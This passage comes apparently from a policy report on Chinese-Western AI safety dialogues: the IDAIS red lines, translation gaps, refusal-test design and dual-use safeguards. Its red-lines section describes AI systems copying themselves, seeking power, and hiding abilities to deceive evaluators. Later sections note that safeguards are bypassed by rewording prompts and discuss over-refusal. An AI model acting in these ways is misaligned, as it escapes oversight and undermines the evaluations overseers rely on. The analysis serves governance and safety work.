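Most signatories are academic computer scientists or specialists in AI governance. The lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* grew from 19 names at Oxford to 32 at Shanghai. Signatories from companies include the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research, who both signed in Beijing, and a researcher at Anthropic, who signed in Venice and Shanghai. The lists also include the organisers' own staff, among them Saad Siddiqui, whose studies of US–Chinese common ground were discussed earlier. The totals therefore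 overstate how many outsiders agreed.

The signatories of the Shanghai statement include two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the state-linked think tank that once filed its chemical safety tests under content security. Mary Robinson, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, signed the Venice statement. These signatures are not evidence of a position on censorship, since people can endorse a statement about catastrophes and still care about what it leaves out.

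### The five Beijing red lines

The second meeting produced the most specific list of dangers. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes five things that no AI system should do or be able to do.

**Autonomous replication or improvement.** No system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The scientists applied this to exact copies and to new systems of similar or greater ability. A system that can copy itself to other computers may survive when its owner switches off the original. One that can improve itself may soon behave differently from the version safety testers examined.

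**Power seeking.** No AI system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". This rule applies to AI systems, not to people or states. An AI agent that opened extra cloud accounts to gain computing power its owner never authorised might break it, but a government that used an obedient AI system to tighten its hold on the country would not. The word "unduly" also leaves much to judgement, since an agent needs some access and resources to do any job.

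Under the red line on weapons, no AI system should make it substantially easier for "actors" to design weapons of mass destruction or breach the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. The treaties give drafters a definition of forbidden weapons that has already been negotiated. But "actors" has no qualifier, so read literally, the red line would stop the United States and China from using AI to design their own nuclear warheads. It is hard to believe that either government would accept that.

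**Cyberattacks.** The scientists wrote that no system should be able to carry out cyberattacks "autonomously" if they would cause serious financial losses or "equivalent harm". Because of the word "autonomously", a criminal who directs each step of an attack with an AI assistant might fall outside this red line, even if the damage were the same. The scientists didn't define "equivalent harm".

**Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines. This protects the tests for those lines, because a system that hides its abilities during an evaluation can make the results worthless. This line doesn't cover a chatbot that lies to voters or repeats government propaganda.

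Three of these lines, on replication, cyberattacks and deception, forbid an ability. A system that could copy itself would cross the replication line even if it had never tried. The line on power seeking forbids only actions. According to the organisers' summary of the Shanghai meeting, the scientists there asked for verifiable red lines on actions that AI must never take, which is closer to the wording on power seeking. Evaluators can watch for an action, but proving that a system lacks an ability is much harder. Under a rule about actions, though, they may catch a dangerous system only after it has done something.

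The scientists in Beijing called their list non-exhaustive and planned to extend it at later meetings, so the text would have allowed someone to propose a line on political manipulation or censorship.

### Risks named, implied and absent

The table below compares all five statements. A risk counts as "named" if the signatories mention it, or a close synonym, as a danger. It counts as "implied" if they refer to another statement that names it. All other risks count as "absent". These include harms that could be covered only by a general word such as "misuse", because people disagree about what that word includes.

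| Risk | Oxford | Beijing | Venice | Shanghai | London |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons uplift | Named | Named | Implied | Absent | Named |
| Cyberattack | Absent | Named | Implied | Absent | Named |
| Loss of control | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Replication | Absent | Named | Implied | Absent | Absent |
| Deception by AI systems | Absent | Named | Implied | Named | Absent |
| Disinformation | Named | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
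| Surveillance | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Discrimination | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Political content | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The Shanghai column relies on summaries by the organisers and by Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the statement, rather than on the statement's full text. "Absent" is therefore less reliable there than in the other columns. For example, the full list of Shanghai demands could refer back to the Beijing red lines, and several entries would then change to "implied".

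The coding rule matters most for the Venice statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). In it, the scientists warned of loss of control and malicious use but described neither in detail. They asked developers to show that their systems wouldn't cross red lines "such as those defined in the IDAIS-Beijing consensus statement". That reference accounts for all four "implied" entries. Futurism, a technology news site, complained that the Venice text was relatively vague about the exact risks and how they might arise. A reader who didn't follow the reference to Beijing could easily get that impression.

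The first statement, from Oxford, comes closest to political content. In it, IDAIS (2023) warned that frontier (the most advanced) AI systems "produce compelling misinformation", and that even aligned systems could "destabilize or disempower existing institutions". A Western reader might take "institutions" to mean courts and newspapers, while a Chinese official might include the Communist Party. The scientists also wanted advanced AI to follow "appropriate norms and values" as well as its designer's intentions, but didn't say who decides which values are appropriate. Both a regulator who enforces core socialist values and someone who wants AI to protect free speech could therefore agree to it.

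These phrases could be read to allow content control, but no signatory endorsed it, so the table marks political content as absent. They illustrate the vague drafting that Stix and Maas warned about. People can also dispute what the Beijing line on replication means, but no reading would turn it into a rule about political speech.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a separate appeal by other organisers, covers a wider range of dangers. It warns of engineered pandemics, but also of widespread disinformation, mass unemployment and systematic human rights violations. So the red-lines format did not force IDAIS to leave such harms out.

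### From escaping AI systems to human attackers

Four of the five Beijing red lines concern what an AI system does by itself, and only the one on weapons concerns helping a person. The Shanghai statement focused on systems that deceive their developers and escape control. Concordia AI noted that earlier statements had placed most of the risk in the future, while the Shanghai signatories wrote that some current systems already showed the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them.

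Nine months later, the scientists at the London meeting put human attackers first. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reprints their full statement in English and Chinese. They predicted that, on current trends, non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. Some frontier systems could already do work that once took specialists weeks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in every major operating system and browser. The scientists thought some damage was likely, but that urgent action could keep it from becoming society-wide.

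The signatories expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. In two years, frontier models had gone from scoring well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them on open-ended questions, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. Controlled studies had also found that people were substantially better at writing virology protocols with AI than with the internet alone. The evidence on hands-on work was more limited. As of mid-2025, models could help non-experts with some laboratory steps. The signatories did not claim that AI already enabled novices to build a biological weapon.

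The London statement mentions loss of control only near the end, where it says current cyber problems should serve as a warning of this and other dangers. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) also gives it little space. This was partly a return to older concerns. At Oxford in 2023, the scientists had already treated malicious users as the near-term danger and escaping AI as a future one, and they had explicitly mentioned terrorists. In the same month as the London meeting, three days after it ended, an American delegation arrived in Shanghai to discuss AI with Chinese experts. By contrast, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* gives loss of control as the shared focus of those talks.

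### Who counts as an offender

Misuse by people is harder to write rules for than misbehaviour by AI systems. To test whether a model will copy itself without approval, American and Chinese laboratories can each put it in an isolated network, give it an ordinary task and watch for copies. They would have to agree on what counts as a copy and as approval, but they wouldn't need to know anything about the user's politics.

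Rules against misuse have to describe a forbidden act, and often a forbidden user too. The London scientists avoided much controversy by choosing extreme acts. Neither government wants someone to shut down its hospitals or release a pathogen that kills large numbers of people, and prosecutors in either country would readily call these crimes.

The users are harder to agree on. In the English footnote, non-state actors include criminal groups, lone individuals and other bodies outside government that have the "intent and capacity to misuse AI capabilities". The Chinese footnote words the definition differently. Because the English definition relies on the word "misuse", someone still has to decide whose intentions are bad.

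The Global AI Governance Initiative (*全球人工智能治理倡议*), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in 2023, calls on countries to prevent the misuse of AI by terrorists, "extremist forces" and transnational organised crime groups. It also opposes using an advantage in AI to manipulate public opinion, spread false information or interfere in another country's political affairs and social order. An American negotiator could probably accept the references to terrorists and crime groups straight away, but would need to ask who the "extremist forces" are.

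This becomes a practical problem once developers control access to their models. The London scientists want "validated defenders" to get early access to models with strong cyber abilities so that they can fix weaknesses before attackers find them. Suppose a group of exiled activists applies because someone keeps breaking into its email accounts. An American developer might well consider the group a defender, while Chinese officials might consider it extremist and object to its getting the model at all. The two sides could disagree about this application even if they agreed that hospitals need protection.

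Sharing information about attackers has the same problem. The scientists ask governments to work with industry to exchange indicators of AI-enabled cyber threats, and they welcome cooperation between developers and police. If a Chinese agency reported someone for using a model to write software that bypasses internet censorship, an American company might consider the software a privacy tool rather than a threat. The London statement doesn't specify which definition of a threat would apply. The safeguards it calls for to protect users' privacy would help, but they wouldn't determine whether the software counts as an attack.

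Other London requests need much less agreement about which people are dangerous. A power company can repair its control systems without knowing who might attack them, and each country can build its own capacity to test models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, as the scientists recommend. Organisers who want to discuss misuse and avoid political disputes could start with these requests. If they also want to discuss access or information sharing, they should first write down which acts are covered and who decides whether a user is dangerous.

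Limiting the discussion to non-state actors also makes it easier for both governments, because neither has to defend its own hackers or weapons programmes. A narrow agenda can thus avoid other difficult subjects besides political content. But the London text puts no comparable pressure on states, although its signatories acknowledge that states used to hold most such abilities.

### The Singapore Consensus

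The Singapore Consensus, a broader project with Chinese and Western participants, sets research priorities, whereas IDAIS mostly asks governments and developers to act. According to The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems* (2025), more than 100 experts from eleven countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on the first edition. They covered only general-purpose AI, which includes systems such as language models that handle many kinds of task.

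Limiting the document to general-purpose systems restricts the technology it covers, not the harms. It doesn't exclude content control, because a chatbot that answers a question about a banned political subject is a general-purpose system.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is a new edition that followed a meeting in May 2026. Its chapter on risk assessment has sections on loss of control, evaluating systems, predicting their effects on society and keeping the evaluations secure. The next chapter covers how developers define a system's purpose, build the system and verify that it works as specified. None of these headings mentions censorship, disinformation or political content. This suggests that the drafters didn't treat content control as a research priority of its own, but headings are limited evidence, since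 the section on effects on society could discuss any of the three.

The dispute could most easily arise in the section on defining a system's purpose. Research on specification helps developers turn a general aim into requirements that a system can follow and testers can check. A method that makes a model more reliably refuse to explain nerve agents might also make it more reliably refuse questions about a banned protest. Chinese and Western scientists could improve the method together while their governments supplied different lists of forbidden answers, so the scientists might make censorship more effective without ever discussing it.

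### What organisers and signatories have said about the scope

The organisers have said much less about what they left out than about what they wanted to discuss. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Russell founded at Berkeley, was one of the hosts of the first meeting. Its *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* gives the meeting's aims as a shared understanding of risks from advanced AI, better-informed talks between governments, and cooperation to prevent "worst-case outcomes".

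FAR.AI's account of the Beijing meeting, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), describes a similar focus on safely developing artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Bengio said at the meeting that the leading AI countries needed to collaborate to understand the risks and avoid catastrophe. That explains why Chinese and Western scientists should meet, but only partly explains why they should leave out political content.

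The Venice signatories came closest to defending a limit on what the talks should cover. They asked states to "carve out AI safety as a cooperative area", separate from the broader competition to develop more capable AI. This argument for protecting safety research from rivalry could also support keeping censorship out of the talks, but the signatories didn't use it that way.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award and Nobel Prize winner, signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. TMTPost, a Chinese technology news outlet, reports his view that nations share a wish to prevent an AI takeover and keep humans in charge. GMT8 Press' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2025), a brief item from the 2025 World AI Conference, quotes him as saying that countries' interests differ but that all of them want to stop AI from replacing humans. This shared interest is a good reason to begin with loss of control. However,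 he was talking about international cooperation in general, and GMT8 Press gives too little of the interview to show whether he had the scope of IDAIS in mind.

Yao also emphasised control in Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*. He said AI might become smarter than humans and hard to control, and that people everywhere could live better if governments handled safety well.

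None of these explanations mentions content security, censorship or political speech. The scope the organisers chose leaves out political content, but any claim that they chose it for that purpose is an inference.

Some evidence supports that inference. The Beijing scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials the day after agreeing on them, and the Shanghai group also met officials. People who expect to hand a document to the Chinese government have a reason not to criticise its censorship. The word "misinformation" also disappeared from the statements at the Beijing meeting, the first held in China. Its omission is consistent with Chinese participants objecting to the word, or with Western participants expecting them to object.

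Misinformation didn't return in the Venice or London statements, although the hosts there were Western. By then the scientists were concentrating on larger disasters, and a chatbot that writes convincing falsehoods may have seemed less urgent than one that helps someone make a pathogen. Discrimination is absent from all five statements, even though Siddiqui and colleagues found moderate agreement between Chinese and American documents on bias. If the organisers had only wanted to avoid arguments with China, they could have included discrimination, so its absence fits better with their stated aim of concentrating on the worst outcomes.

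## Checking whether both sides mean the same thing

Drafters can use four checks to find phrases, such as "preventing misuse", that would let political content back into a joint text. They define the important terms in both languages, compare the two versions, ask both sides how the text applies to hard cases, and agree on a test for compliance. The later checks take more work, but they also reveal disagreements that don't show up in dictionary definitions.

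### Defining terms in both languages

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has made the most sustained attempt to check whether both sides mean the same thing. The two teams set up a working group on terminology, which first met by video. The Chinese host, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), reports that the experts discussed a list of entries and agreed that each side would provide its own explanations. So there are two parallel glossaries, although China Daily describes a "shared glossary". Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, told the newspaper that the exercise was about "understanding why we define things differently".

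Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) gives the American definitions. The American experts took many of them from the Defense Department and other government sources but present none as official. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) defines 26 terms, using the Chinese army's dictionary, national standards and government papers. Its working group of 14 included two professors from the National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels. Most of the early entries concern weapons, drones and military command, so they are of limited use to someone drafting a text about chatbots.

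The teams turned to AI risks at a meeting in Munich in February 2025. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), they proposed 20 terms and each side defined nine. Brookings published nine new definitions the following month and one more in January 2026. According to Tsinghua CISS, by June 2026 the dialogue had run for 14 rounds and each side had published three reports on terminology. An organiser with a three-day meeting can't work through a glossary at that pace and would do better to pick the few words on which the joint text depends.

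"Loss of control" is probably one of those words. Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, wrote the Chinese entry in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). He found no established Chinese definition of the term as applied to AI, so he built one from its general meaning and the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. The table compares his entry and three others with their American counterparts.

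| Term | American experts | Chinese experts |
|---|---|---|
| Controllability | People can understand, regulate and manage a system's decisions and output | People can direct, supervise, suspend or stop a system, so that it complies with ethical, legal and safety standards |
| Loss of control | People cannot direct or oversee a system, for example because it deceives them or copies itself | A system departs from the aims people set, or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene |
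| Transparency | People can get information about a system's design, training and use | People can understand how a system works, but transparency must not harm national interests |
| Meaningful human control | Informed decisions by operators, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, tested weapons and trained users | Not an official military term; people confirm critical steps, such as the choice of target |

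The two definitions of loss of control look similar. But Li also lists a "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, in which terrorists learn from an AI model how to make them. Most Western researchers would call that misuse, because the model is doing what its user asked. The difference matters little if a text covers both dangers, but if it covers only loss of control, a Chinese signatory might believe that it covers weapons knowledge while an American believes that it doesn't.

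Li's general explanation of "out of control" is broader than his definition for AI, which doesn't mention rules. He writes that something is out of control when it cannot behave according to "established rules or human intentions". China's content rules are established rules, so on this reading a chatbot that praised a banned protest would be out of control even if its operator could switch it off. Li doesn't draw that conclusion, but a chair who wants to exclude that reading should ask about it.

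The entries on controllability have the same weakness. The Chinese experts require compliance with legal standards, and under Chinese law companies must uphold core socialist values. The American entry doesn't solve the problem, because "regulating output" also describes censorship.

Defining terms can also reveal disagreements within one side. The American experts define catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that permanently harms at least 20 percent of a nation's population, or at once makes at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. Twenty percent is about 280 million people in China and fewer than 80,000 in Iceland. A pathogen that killed or permanently injured 30 million people in China would not meet the population threshold, though an IDAIS signatory would almost certainly call it a catastrophe.

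### "Controllable" and "malicious use" in Xi's speech

Drafters often borrow language from leaders' speeches because officials find it hard to object to. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), the official English text of his July address to the World AI Conference, Xi wanted AI to be "secure and controllable" and called on countries to "prevent abuses and malicious use". Drafters may be tempted to borrow both phrases.

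An American researcher would probably take "controllable" to mean that people can correct a system or stop it. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that the Chinese term, *kekong* (可控), can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Kimmel similarly writes that when countries call for "controllability" and "reliability", one may want to protect users while another may want to protect its own industry and national security against foreign threats.

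The context of Xi's speech gives some support to the researcher's reading. A few lines later, Xi asked countries to ensure that AI is "always under human control". Arcesati reports that he also spoke of *shikong* (失控), or loss of control, in his first known use of the term for AI specifically. But she isn't sure that China's leaders share the international safety community's worry about misaligned systems. To her, an essay published in the party's main theory journal the day before the speech seemed to favour a wider idea of human control, which includes preserving human judgement and power.

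"Malicious use" is less clear, because Xi named neither a user nor an act. In the Brookings podcast, published earlier that month, Edelman also used the term, but applied it to non-state actors, biological weapons and hacking. Xi and Edelman could probably both sign a statement that included those examples. If it left them out, a Chinese regulator could take the term to cover political rumours, and an American could take it to cover a government's use of AI to track its critics.

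As with "misuse", drafters can replace both phrases with more specific wording. "Controllable", for example, could become "the operator can stop the system at any time and confirm that it has stopped". If a delegation insists on the original phrase, there is good reason to ask what the replacement left out.

### Comparing the two texts

Even careful definitions can change in translation. The drafters can check for this by having someone who hasn't seen the English version translate the Chinese version back into English, then comparing the two English texts line by line. Most differences will be stylistic, but the drafters need to correct any that change who or what the text covers, or how much anyone has to do.

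Xi's speech provides two small examples. He asked how people can guarantee *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions. The official translation uses "security", while *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a translation edited by the newsletter Sinocism, uses "safety". The official translation also mentions "inherent and secondary" risks. "Secondary" here translates *yansheng* (衍生), which translators of the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 had rendered as "derivative". In the framework, derivative risks are a broad class that includes both loss of control and social change. An English reader who didn't notice that "secondary" and "derivative" translate the same word could miss how much it covers.

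The IDAIS London statement is a better test because scientists from both countries signed it. Tsinghua AIR publishes an English text labelled as the original and a Chinese text labelled as the official translation. The two texts match almost everywhere, including in the recommendations. The table shows four places where they differ, with the Chinese translated back into English.

| English original | Official Chinese version | What changes |
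|---|---|---|
| Non-state actors include individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI | Non-state actors are those without government authorisation, with motives that include ideology and economic gain | Who is covered |
| Classifiers should distinguish legitimate from malicious use | Classifiers should distinguish lawful from malicious use | Possibly, who decides what is acceptable |
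| Some damage from cyberattacks is now likely | Some damage is now hard to avoid | How certain the warning is |
| Trillions of dollars and millions of lives are at stake | Hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives are at stake | The size of the danger |

The English and Chinese footnotes on non-state actors cover different groups. A private hacking firm that breaks into foreign companies on a government's orders fits the English footnote, because it is a non-governmental entity with the intent and capacity to do harm. It falls outside the Chinese footnote because it has government authorisation.

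The Chinese footnote clearly covers a group of dissidents, because the group has no government authorisation and its motives are ideological. Read literally, it also covers a charity and a commercial software company, so it is too broad to identify offenders by itself. In the main text, the scientists limited the term to offenders by putting "malicious" (恶意) before "non-state actors". In the English footnote, "misuse" serves much of the same purpose, but the scientists defined neither word.

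The mention of ideology, which will probably stand out to Western readers, is weak evidence of a plan to include dissidents. Terrorists have ideological motives too, and British law defines terrorism partly by whether it aims to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause.

The English footnote depends on intent, which Kimmel describes as a problem in a 2015 agreement between Xi and the Obama administration. They agreed that neither government would support hacking to steal trade secrets if the intent was to give companies a competitive advantage. Neither side trusted the other to judge intent, and Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable. The London scientists weren't writing a treaty, but a treaty based on their footnote would have the same difficulty.

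In the Chinese version, the closing figure for money is about ten times too low and the one for lives about ten times too high, which suggests that the translation was simply loose. Translators easily lose or gain a zero when converting large numbers from English, because Chinese has separate words for ten thousand and a hundred million. Someone with a political reason to play the danger up or down would presumably have moved both figures in the same direction. If the drafters missed these errors, they may well have missed the footnote too.

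Whatever its cause, the footnote matters more than the figures, because an official may one day look up who counts as a non-state actor, and nobody will have to decide a case using the figures. The scientists didn't say which version prevails if the two conflict.

The difference between "legitimate" and "lawful" is harder to attribute to anyone, because the Chinese word *hefa* (合法) is an ordinary translation of both. The sentence concerns biological misuse, where an unlawful act will usually also be illegitimate. But if drafters copied it into a section on cybersecurity, they would need a different word, because software that gets around censorship may be unlawful in China and legitimate to an American.

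People can understand a phrase differently even when it is translated perfectly. Dong writes in an article for Tsinghua CISS that China promotes AI safety as a "global public good" to argue that a few nations shouldn't monopolise the governance of AI risks. The IDAIS scientists had used the same phrase in the title of their Venice statement. An economist might take it to mean that each country is tempted to let others pay for safety, since everyone benefits from it. Comparing the English and Chinese texts would not reveal this difference, but asking people to apply the phrase might.

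### Putting hard cases to both sides

Sun and Zhang (2024), both then at Tsinghua CISS, suggested in *AI: What Should Be Discussed?* bringing case studies and specific scenarios into the official talks. They hoped cases would turn attention from bilateral disagreements to common problems. Cases are at least as useful for finding disagreements hidden by a shared phrase.

Participants should answer separately and in writing, before they hear one another. For each case they can say whether the draft covers it and give a one-line reason. The reasons matter because two people may exclude the same case on different grounds, and the next case will then divide them. A set for a draft on "malicious use" might look like this:

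| Case | What it tests |
|---|---|
| A terrorist asks a model how to make a nerve agent | Whether the draft covers the obvious case |
| A chemistry teacher asks how nerve agents affect the body | Where information becomes help with a weapon |
| A security company uses a model to break into a client's network, with permission | Whether consent makes an attack acceptable |
| A private company uses a model to break into foreign firms on a government's orders | Whether official authorisation does |
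| A dissident group uses a model to write software that gets round censorship | Whether breaking content rules counts as misuse |
| The same group uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers | Whether the act matters more than the actor |

The fifth case is the most revealing for a dialogue that has tried to leave politics out. Most American participants would probably not call the group's conduct misuse, since their government has funded software of this kind. A Chinese official probably would, because China restricts unauthorised ways around its internet controls. A Chinese scientist might privately disagree with the official but be unable to say so at the meeting.

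The London statement doesn't make clear whether it covers the software. The software seems to fall outside the attacks that the scientists describe, but their requests to monitor "misuse" and share information about it could be read as including or excluding the software.

Some Chinese writing separates catastrophic risk from political content. Sun and Zhang list malicious use by non-state actors separately from risks to social order, and their examples of the latter are unemployment and the need to retrain workers. However, the first remedy they suggest for malicious use is "values advocacy", which a content regulator would consider part of its job.

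The drawback of raising the dissident case is that it brings censorship back into talks from which the organisers had removed it. A neutral question would be less provocative. Participants could consider an employee who uses a model to get round an office web filter, or the chair could ask only whether the draft covers software that just gives people access to blocked information. Chinese participants may find such questions easier to answer, but the answers will be less informative, because someone who thinks office filters are trivial can still think state censorship is essential.

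The participants can repair the draft without agreeing about dissidents. If their answers differ, they can narrow the text until the disputed case clearly falls outside it. For example, "preventing malicious use" might become "preventing attacks that disable hospitals, water supplies or power grids". The new wording still covers the hospital attack, whoever carries it out, but leaves out the censorship software without anyone having to say whether it is good or bad. Both sides have reason to want hospital attacks covered.

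### Agreeing on what counts as compliance

Two sides may agree on every case they have discussed and still test for different things, as the contrast between content-security and uplift tests for chemical risks showed. A promise that models will "refuse dangerous requests" therefore needs a test that both sides have agreed on.

China already has detailed rules of this kind. TC260 issued its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (TC260-003) in 2024. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The company also needs two banks of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. In a sample of at least 300 questions from each, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those it should refuse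 and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 replaced TC260-003 in November 2025 and appears to keep these sizes and pass rates. Anyone basing a compliance test on these figures should first check them against the current Chinese text.

The questions a model should refuse must mainly cover core socialist values and discrimination. TC260 lists the promotion of terrorism under core socialist values, so a question about a bomb could be included, but the 95 percent refusal score does not measure weapons safety. A foreign reader who sees only the score could easily think it does.

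An invented example shows how far wrong that reader could go. Suppose a company has a bank of 500 prompts that its model should refuse. Of these, 400 are political and 100 ask for help with weapons. The model refuses all 400 political prompts and 75 of the weapons prompts:

(400 + 75) ÷ 500 = 95 percent

The model passes even though it answered a quarter of the requests for help with weapons. If the company reported results by category, it would have to publish refusal rates of 100 percent for political content and 75 percent for weapons, which would expose the problem.

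The problem grows as the share of weapons prompts shrinks. A 95 percent pass rate allows 25 wrong answers out of 500, and all 25 could be in the most dangerous category. The next table assumes that the model refuses every political prompt.

| Weapons prompts among the 500 | Weapons prompts the model can answer and still pass | Share of weapons prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 25% |
| 50 | 25 | 50% |
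| 25 | 25 | 100% |

With only 25 weapons prompts in the bank, a model could answer every one of them and pass. Testing a random sample wouldn't reliably catch this. In the original example, a sample of 300 would contain about 240 political and 60 weapons prompts, and the model would answer 15 of the 60 on average. The pass rate allows exactly 15 failures, so the model would have a slightly better than even chance of passing.

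Reporting by category helps only if each category has enough prompts. A model that answers one weapons request in eight would still refuse all 20 prompts in a 20-prompt test about 7 percent of the time, but it would almost never refuse all 100 in a 100-prompt test. The two sides would also need to weight the prompts, because otherwise a correct answer about the history of nerve gas would count as much against a model as a working recipe.

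They would need harmless prompts in each category too. A model can score 100 percent on the weapons prompts by refusing all questions about chemistry, which would make it useless to the teacher in the earlier case. China's rules address over-refusal with the bank of questions a model should answer, but a joint test would need such questions specifically about chemistry, biology and computer security.

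A written compliance test can be fairly short. It should list the categories, the number of prompts and pass mark for each, and the rule for judging answers. Whether governments would let their institutes exchange the prompts themselves is a separate and harder question.

### Safeguards that serve either purpose

Companies probably use much the same methods to pass a weapons test as to pass a censorship test. Refusal training is the clearest example. Developers collect prompts, mark the ones the model should refuse, and adjust the model until it is more likely to refuse those and similar prompts. This procedure works whether the marked prompts concern nerve agents or a banned protest.

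Filters work outside the model. A developer trains a separate program, called a classifier, on examples of acceptable and unacceptable text. The classifier scores each prompt or answer, and the service blocks anything above a chosen score. Developers can also use a classifier to remove documents from the model's training data, such as papers on making viruses more infectious or newspaper reports about a massacre.

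Misuse monitoring looks for suspicious patterns in an account's requests over time, and may include checking the user's identity before giving access to sensitive functions. A biologist, for example, might have to prove that she works at a vetted institution. A government could use the same records to find out who keeps asking about a jailed politician. TC260 already tells companies to cut off users who repeatedly enter forbidden prompts, and a company could enforce that rule with much of the software that catches people planning to poison someone.

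Chinese experts describe one of these methods in terms that fit both purposes. Li lists the "safety guardrails" of the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 among the measures against loss of control. These guardrails check a model's inputs and outputs to stop data leaks, prompt attacks and undesired answers. Tsinghua CISS's English text describes them as ensuring the "controllability, compliance, and safety of generated content". A bank would want such a system to stop its chatbot from revealing customers' accounts, and a propaganda department might want it to block politically unwanted answers.

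The London scientists describe current model safeguards as "fragile and routinely bypassed", especially in models anyone can download. A terrorist can exploit that fragility by rewording a question until the model answers, and a Chinese student can do the same to learn about a forbidden event. A general technique that stopped the terrorist might also stop the student.

It is uncertain how much a dialogue would add to Chinese censorship. Chinese companies have had to control political output since 2023 and have strong commercial reasons to get good at it. Much of the research on refusals and classifiers is public, so a company can use it without attending an IDAIS meeting. It is hard to find any study that measures how far work on catastrophic risk has improved censorship. One more joint statement would probably add little, but a joint research programme on making refusals harder to bypass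 could add more.

A safeguard's training procedure can serve any purpose, but prompts about producing a particular nerve agent are of little use to a censor. Organisers who worry about aiding censorship would therefore want to share the prompts and withhold the general techniques. Governments will usually want the opposite, because good weapons prompts can contain dangerous information. No choice of topic removes this conflict entirely, but work on screening DNA orders or repairing flaws in hospital software largely avoids it, since neither depends on deciding what a chatbot may say.

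### Whether a named list of harms keeps the purposes apart

Supporters of a narrow agenda can reasonably reply that if the two sides list the harms they mean, such as chemical weapons and attacks on power grids, nobody can honestly claim that they have endorsed controls on political speech. The scientists would be responsible for the list they signed, not for every way somebody might use a classifier.

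The reply is right about the text, provided that each item on the list passes the four checks. "Help in making a chemical weapon" does well. The Chemical Weapons Convention already defines "chemical weapon" in both English and Chinese, hard cases mostly concern how much help is too much, and testers can write prompts for it. "Attacks that disable hospitals" also does well, because people can recognise the result without discussing the attacker's politics. "Manipulation of public opinion" fails as soon as the two sides try to define it. Adding it to the list would bring back the whole dispute, however short and specific the other items were.

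A list also improves testing. In the invented example, the joint test would contain only the 100 weapons prompts, and the company would fail it with 75 percent. The company could still pass the Chinese regulator's separate test with 95 percent. With separate scores, results on the 400 political prompts could no longer make the model look safer than it is.

A list of harms can't restrict how the technology is used. A company that builds a better filter for the listed harms can retrain it on political material without breaking the agreement. The scientists could promise not to do this themselves, but participants from Chinese companies could hardly sign such a promise, because the law requires them to filter political content. The list separates what the two sides have agreed to from what each does at home, but it won't keep censors from using safety research.

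The wording around the list needs as much care as the items, because phrases such as "including but not limited to" turn a closed list into a set of examples. The Chinese footnote to the London statement uses that phrase for the motives of non-state actors, and the Beijing scientists called their red lines non-exhaustive. It makes sense to leave room for new dangers, since nobody in 2023 could have written a complete list for 2026. Drafters can do this by stating that the list covers only the harms it names, and that a new harm can be added only if both sides agree in writing after it has gone through the same four checks.

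## Political harms that the scope leaves out

A closed list of harms makes clear to both sides what they have agreed to, but critics can still object to what it leaves out. Their most serious objection is that the word "catastrophic" implies the organisers chose the largest harms AI could do. Some researchers count AI-enabled dictatorship among the largest, yet the list covers only weapons and runaway systems.

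### Repression as a catastrophe

The argument goes like this:

1. What makes a harm catastrophic is its scale and, many would add, that people can't undo it. The cause doesn't matter.
2. AI could help a small group control a whole society, and keep control for much longer than past dictators managed.
3. That would hurt people on the scale of a society, so it meets the same standard as an engineered pandemic.
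4. Organisers who list pandemics and omit dictatorship must therefore be using a second standard, and they should say what it is.

Several researchers accept the first and third steps. *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, lists "AI-Enabled Dictatorship" as a possible catastrophe alongside human extinction and human disempowerment. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, likewise discusses an extreme and perhaps irreversible concentration of power, as well as bioterrorism and the release of uncontrolled AI systems.

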